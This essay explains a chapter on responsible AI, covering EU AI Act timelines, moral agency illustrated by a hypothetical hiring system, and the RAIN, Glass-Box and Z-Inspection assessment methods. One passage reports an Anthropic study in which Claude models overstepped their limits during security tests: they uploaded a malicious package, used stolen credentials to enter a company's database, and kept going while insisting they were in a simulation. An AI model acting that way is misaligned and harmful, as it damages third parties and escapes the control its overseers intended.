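As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

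Even after that date, the rules might not cover THEMIS. If a private company puts a high-risk system into service before the rules start, the rules will apply only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. Protostrategos could launch THEMIS now, leave its design unchanged and avoid the new duties. Redesigning it later to remove the preference for sport might bring it under the rules, which gives the company a reason not to fix it.

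So far, the Act mainly requires an employer like Protostrategos to support AI literacy among the staff who work with such systems. The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union weakened this duty in the same amendment. Companies previously had to ensure sufficient literacy, but now they have to take measures to support it without guaranteeing any particular level. The Act's bans on certain practices are also in force, but they aren't aimed at ordinary CV screening. For now, Helena's best protection is discrimination law.

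### Moral agency and superintelligence

Some students argued that THEMIS couldn't have discriminated against Helena because it isn't sentient and has no interest in treating anyone unjustly. They held that the employees who designed it had discriminated against her. Methnani and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems are artefacts that people design and use for a purpose, so the moral agents are the designers, developers and users. They write that people cannot, and arguably should not, assign moral agency to a machine.

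The claim that people *cannot* do so depends on what machines are, and the chapter offers little argument for it beyond the fact that humans make them. Somebody could accept this and still ask whether a machine might one day understand moral reasons. The claim that people *should not* do so has a more practical basis, which holds whatever one thinks about the minds of machines. If Protostrategos could blame THEMIS, nobody at the company would have to answer for Helena's rejection.

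To keep a human responsible, Methnani and colleagues adopt a requirement called tracing, under which at least one identifiable person involved in designing or running a system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. Protostrategos seems to fail this requirement. It knows who built THEMIS, but nobody had noticed the preference for sport until Helena complained.

The chapter describes an experiment that suggests people blame machines quite readily. Participants used virtual reality to ride in a car that faced a version of the trolley problem, in which it had to choose whom to harm in a crash. Every car drove itself, but the researchers told one group that a human was driving. That group blamed the driver less than participants who knew the car was automated blamed the car. Participants blamed the car most when an explanation afterwards presented the decision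 as the car's own. This complicates the view of Methnani and colleagues that transparency helps hold people accountable. An explanation of THEMIS's decision might likewise draw attention away from the people who chose its training data.

Their remarks on superintelligence, by which they mean AI "smart enough" to overthrow humanity, also stem from their view of AI as an artefact. They object to the phrase "an AI" because it presents the technology as a being separate from humans. They think this encourages talk of superintelligence, which may mislead the public into thinking nobody can effectively regulate or control AI, and adds to the idea of a race towards some ultimate algorithm. They present no evidence about what the public concludes from such talk. It could have the opposite effect, and they themselves observe in their introduction that fearful stories about AI reinforce the need for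 policy.

Whether a system is a moral agent is also separate from whether its makers can control it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI developer Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

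The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

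These findings show that concern about losing control of AI can rest on recorded behaviour as well as on science fiction, though they don't make Claude a moral agent or involve a machine trying to overthrow anyone. Anthropic's checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe, much as THEMIS had passed its internal tests. People still played a part, since Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

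## RAIN: turning policies into scored requirements

After the exercise, Methnani and colleagues present RAIN (Responsible AI Norms), which they intend for companies like Protostrategos. An organisation uses it to break policies down into specific risks, pick out the ones that apply to its own system, and score how well it handles each. RAIN builds on two earlier methods for turning values into requirements.

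### Value-Sensitive Design and the Glass-Box

Value-Sensitive Design designs technology around ethical values. A design team starts with a value that matters for the project, identifies the groups the technology will affect, and lists the harms and benefits for each group. It links these to further values, decides which values matter most, and looks for conflicts between them. Then it turns the values into norms, which are rules for a particular setting, and the norms into design requirements. The team does this by hand and repeats it as the project develops, because much of the benefit comes from the discussion.

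A relation of the form "X counts as Y in context Z" connects the levels. Raising a hand counts as making a bid in an auction room, but not in a classroom. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example that when a customer applies for a mortgage, revealing only the information that the tax agency already has counts as respecting privacy. A hospital couldn't use this rule, since doctors need to know things that the tax agency doesn't. If the relation is written down, a customer who disagrees can see exactly which step to dispute. Logicians have also formalised it, so software can keep track of the links.

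In the Glass-Box approach, people interpret values as norms, and then turn those norms into requirements on a system's inputs and outputs. They then observe the inputs and outputs through formal verification, simulation or monitoring. They don't need to see inside the system, which helps when a supplier keeps its code secret or nobody can explain a neural network's calculations.

For privacy, the bank would check that only the permitted data enter the system. Fairness takes more work. One possible norm is that the bank should grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income, which an auditor can check from a single application. Another is that customers in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100 of each other, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. To check this, the auditor has to compare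 many applications, and the definition of "similar" can introduce bias. If the bank looks at expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs.

A norm that works today can also fail later. A cap on mortgage interest at one and a half times the central bank's rate may be sensible in ordinary years, but if that rate falls to zero, lenders can't charge any interest.

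The chapter also describes a method from *Interrogating the Black Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and Nieves, 2021). An "investigator" program asks an opaque system a structured series of questions to find out whether it follows a policy. When similar inputs produce conflicting results, the method treats the results as arguments that attack each other and applies formal rules of argumentation to judge whether the system follows the policy consistently.

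### Breaking a policy down

Brännström, Theodorou and Dignum (2022), in *Let it RAIN for Social Good*, see two limits in the Glass-Box approach. Somebody has to interpret the values afresh for every application, which takes expertise and may give different results each time. The approach also concentrates on what a machine can measure, although many risks come from how an organisation uses a system. They address the first problem with a set of norms that organisations can reuse, and the second by accepting questionnaires and documents as evidence alongside automatic tests.

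They store the norms in a structure called the RAIN graph, which holds four main kinds of item:

| Item | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value | One ethical concern | Data governance |
| Stakeholder | A group whose interests are at stake | End users |
| Context feature | A fact about the system or its use | It handles personal data |
| RAI norm | A risk that the feature poses to the value for that group | Poor governance of end users' personal data |

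Experts build the graph with two procedures, which the paper calls algorithms, although people carry out the steps that need judgement. The decomposition algorithm starts from an existing policy, such as the European Commission expert group's guidelines. The experts split each broad value into single concerns, so that privacy becomes the right to privacy, data protection and data governance. They add any stakeholders and context features the policy mentions. Then, for each problem the policy raises, they identify which value it threatens, for whom, and what must be true of a system for the problem to arise. They record the answer as an RAI norm and attach requirements for dealing with the risk.

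When the experts add a second policy, they merge the parts it shares with the first. If the two policies define fairness differently, the graph keeps both definitions as separate values. The hypothetical lender could see how it scores on equal opportunity and on equal outcome, but it would still have to decide which to pursue.

The expansion algorithm adds context features that the policies don't mention. For each new feature, such as remote processing (having a computer elsewhere process the data), the experts check whether it threatens any value for any stakeholder in the graph, and add a norm wherever it does. In the paper's example, remote processing leads to norms under privacy, robustness and transparency. The experts delete any feature that threatens no value.

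### A voice-controlled home for elderly care

The paper's running example is a public body considering buying a voice-controlled home system for elderly care. It assesses the system in three layers.

In the context layer, the buyer establishes that the system processes data remotely, handles personal data, interacts in a human-like way, depends on language, serves vulnerable people and controls a stove. The buyer also identifies the relevant stakeholders, who are end users, developers, procurers and auditors. These facts determine which norms apply, so the buyer of a system that can't operate a stove wouldn't see the questions about stoves. This layer addresses a problem that Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) report in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*. Many of the robustness questions on the Commission's long list concerned cyberattacks, but the devices they were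 assessing had no internet connection.

In the assessment layer, the buyer checks how well the supplier has dealt with each risk. The supplier has put security measures around the stove and supports several languages. However, the service doesn't need remote processing, which the supplier uses to collect marketing data. The human-like speech raises a transparency concern, especially with vulnerable users.

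The results layer combines the scores by value, policy, stakeholder or feature. The system scores well on national safety standards but badly on the Commission's guidelines, especially on privacy. It also breaks the buyer's own guidelines, and the buyer rejects it. The developer could raise the privacy score by processing recordings inside the home, and might then improve the system further by making its speech less human-like.

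Brännström and colleagues describe the switch to local processing as a concrete technical and business problem, no longer an abstract ethical one. This is progress for an engineer, because "process the recordings locally" is an instruction that somebody can carry out and check. The business problem may be harder, since the developer would have to give up the marketing data it wanted. A device could also process speech locally and still send the company a list of its owner's requests, so the buyer would need to check what leaves the home as well as where the processing happens.

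RAIN makes continuous assessment possible because the organisation can repeat any layer without rebuilding the graph. If an update moves speech processing back to a remote server, the related norms apply again. If a policy changes, experts can merge the new version. Automatic tests can run for as long as the system is in use. The context can also change while the software stays the same. For example, if Protostrategos sold THEMIS to a charity with few ex-military applicants, the preference for sport would affect different people. Somebody has to notice such a change and update the facts, but the paper doesn't specify who.

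### Why one bad score decides the result

Suppose Protostrategos used RAIN to assess how fairly THEMIS treats job applicants, on a scale where 5 is best. The norms and ratings here are invented:

| Risk to applicants | Rating |
|---|---|
| THEMIS relies on a proxy for disability | 1 |
| Applicants don't know that software screens them | 4 |
| Rejected applicants can't get a human review | 4 |
| Text about disability reaches the system | 5 |

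Under the rule in the 2022 paper, a category's score is the lowest score within it, so THEMIS gets 1 for fairness even though the average is 3.5.

The rule counteracts what Brännström and colleagues call ethics washing, which is doing well on less relevant matters to make up for major failures elsewhere. If the company left the proxy alone and raised both of its 4s to 5, the average would rise to 4 but the worst score would still be 1. The company has to deal with the preference for sport to improve the result.

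The drawback is that very different systems can get the same result. A company with four ratings of 1 scores no lower than THEMIS, and a company that improves everything except its weakest point appears to have made no progress. One mistaken rating can decide the outcome. A more detailed graph also creates more chances for a low score, so comparing two systems is fair only if their assessors used the same graph. A company could still publish the individual ratings next to the combined score.

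The rule may also tempt companies to omit facts. If Protostrategos did not report the feature that makes the proxy norm apply, the remaining ratings would be 4, 4 and 5, and its fairness score would rise from 1 to 4. If the score were an average, it would rise by less than one point. An outside auditor would therefore need to check the facts in the context layer as carefully as the ratings.

The formal model in the 2022 paper uses a scale of three levels of violation, with higher numbers for more serious violations, while Methnani and colleagues use five levels of maturity. The difference matters little for the method, because the 2022 paper allows any number of levels and mentions a five-step scale in describing the assessment layer. Their chapter doesn't explain how to combine the ratings, so the worst-score rule comes only from the 2022 paper.

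### What the experts still have to judge

RAIN organises expert judgement but doesn't replace it. The home system has six context features and four groups of stakeholders. With only seven values, experts would have to consider 168 combinations, and each new feature would add another 28. The algorithm doesn't determine whether remote processing threatens the privacy of an elderly user, so the experts have to know or find out.

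Brännström and colleagues reply that experts do this work once and many organisations can then reuse it, including those that can't afford their own experts. Their argument is good for recurring risks, such as those of remote processing. But an organisation that reuses the graph also inherits its mistakes and misses part of the discussion that Value-Sensitive Design and the Glass-Box approach deliberately left to people. A care provider could score well against an interpretation of dignity that none of its residents had discussed. The provider can add its own policy to the graph, but it would then need some of the expertise that reuse was supposed to save.

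The paper's test of completeness is weaker. A graph has "coverage" of a policy if running the decomposition algorithm on that policy again wouldn't change the graph. It has coverage of an area of use, such as home automation, if running the expansion algorithm on the features of that area wouldn't change it. But experts who overlooked a risk the first time may well overlook it again, and the graph would then pass. A more informative test would be to give the same policy to a second group of experts who hadn't seen the graph, and count the new norms they added.

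In the home example, for instance, the list of stakeholders leaves out visitors and care workers, although a voice-controlled system could record them too. Processing the recordings locally would reduce the risk to them, but they still might not know that the device was listening. The list also omits people further back in the supply chain. In *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024) argue that most methods for checking AI concentrate on harms from its use and miss earlier ones, such as exploitative mining and low-paid data labelling. RAIN could include these groups if someone thought to add them to the list.

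RAIN is also hard to apply to general-purpose models. It depends on knowing how people will use a system, and the maker of a model that can write code, give medical information and chat with lonely people can't list every use in advance. Thomas and colleagues note that such models, which companies adapt to many contexts, have made AI supply chains drastically more complex.

The 2022 paper proposes assessing complex products in parts, from individual modules upwards and from the organisation downwards, though it doesn't discuss this case. That approach would help a care home that buys a chatbot for one purpose, because the home can describe its residents and what it wants the chatbot to do. It would help the model's maker much less, and the care home's answers would go out of date once residents started asking the chatbot about their medication.

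### The missing field tests

It is hard to say whether RAIN works in practice, because nobody appears to have published results from using it. Brännström demonstrated a working version in December 2021 at a university seminar, *RAIN* (Brännström, 2021). The next month, *Another startup on the AI top list* (Wester, 2022) reported that RAIN's three developers had founded a company, VeRAI, which was trying out an assessment tool with selected industrial and public partners. The 2022 paper nevertheless lists field testing as future work, while the 2023 chapter says tests with partners in the Nordic countries were under way.

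Umeå University also promised these tests on its page about the project, which ran from 2020 to 2021, but gives no results there. As of December 2026, no published results from 2023 onwards seem to exist. Companies may have used the tool privately without reporting the results. It remains unknown how long an assessment takes, whether two assessors would give the same scores, and whether RAIN finds problems that a checklist misses.

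Brännström has since published assessments of real recruitment systems, but with a different method, which maps what information each person or program has at each step of a decision. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) studies a recruitment company that used AI to match candidates to jobs. The recruiters didn't know that when the client supplied a job description, the tool ignored theirs. The tool removed gendered language before comparing candidates with jobs, but the recruiters and the client could still discriminate at later steps. The researchers interviewed two recruiters and a developer, but no candidates.

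*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026), by the same three researchers, describes their assessment of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat, and separate models score each answer. The supplier's tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in the most-used scoring models. In certain cases, though, outsourced human assessors did the scoring. They saw the whole interview, which gave them more opportunity for bias, and the tool didn't show recruiters which scores came from people.

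RAIN could include a norm about undisclosed human scoring only if somebody had already listed such scoring as a context feature. Here the researchers found it by following the process. Their map also showed that the recruiters' influence depends on where the municipality uses the tool. The municipality could use it as a first filter, alongside the recruiters' video interviews, or in place of those interviews, which would leave the recruiters with the least influence. The software would be the same in each case, so a RAIN assessment would need to record where in the process the buyer planned to use it.

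When the researchers returned three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and new documentation routines. This is modest evidence that an assessment can change what an organisation does. It comes from a single case, and Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that the client paid for the assessment.

### Z-Inspection

Z-Inspection, an assessment process run by an international group of volunteers, has a longer public record. Vetter and colleagues, who developed and used it, report on five real systems. Four were medical: one estimated the risk of heart disease, one detected cardiac arrest during emergency calls, one helped dermatologists understand AI predictions about skin lesions, and one helped radiologists assess the lungs of COVID-19 patients. The fifth monitored the health of heathland from satellite images.

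An assessment has three phases. In the set-up phase, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, agree on what to examine, and assemble a team that includes technical, legal, ethical and subject experts. In the assess phase, the team works through scenarios of how people will use the system and asks its owners for evidence to support their claims. Separate groups describe the problems they see in their own words before the team matches these to the seven requirements in the Commission's guidelines. In the resolve phase, the team recommends remedies or explains the trade-offs the owners face. It may also arrange to monitor the system afterwards, since new data or new user habits can make the assessment out of date.

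This reverses the order in RAIN, where assessors begin with norms that experts have already written. A team that starts with its own words is more likely to notice something that nobody had listed, such as a preference for sport. But it has to start almost from scratch each time, and Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts for every assessment. Once a suitable graph existed, RAIN would probably be much cheaper for a small organisation checking an ordinary product.

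Experts who build a RAIN graph have to decide which value to link each risk to. The largest Z-Inspection assessment, of the COVID-19 system, provides some evidence that experts can disagree on this kind of decision. More than 40 experts identified over 50 issues, and different groups assigned similar issues to very different requirements. The team needed language-processing software to find the overlaps before people could agree on a final list. Under RAIN's worst-score rule, the choice of value could determine whether a system fails on privacy or on transparency.

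Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their process relies on subjective judgements and on owners cooperating in good faith. Because the experts were unpaid, the teams couldn't carry out some checks they might have wanted, including code reviews. The creators of the process wrote the article themselves, and it doesn't test whether another team would have reached the same findings. Owners can also ignore the recommendations, and the researchers say they are still working out how to persuade owners to act.
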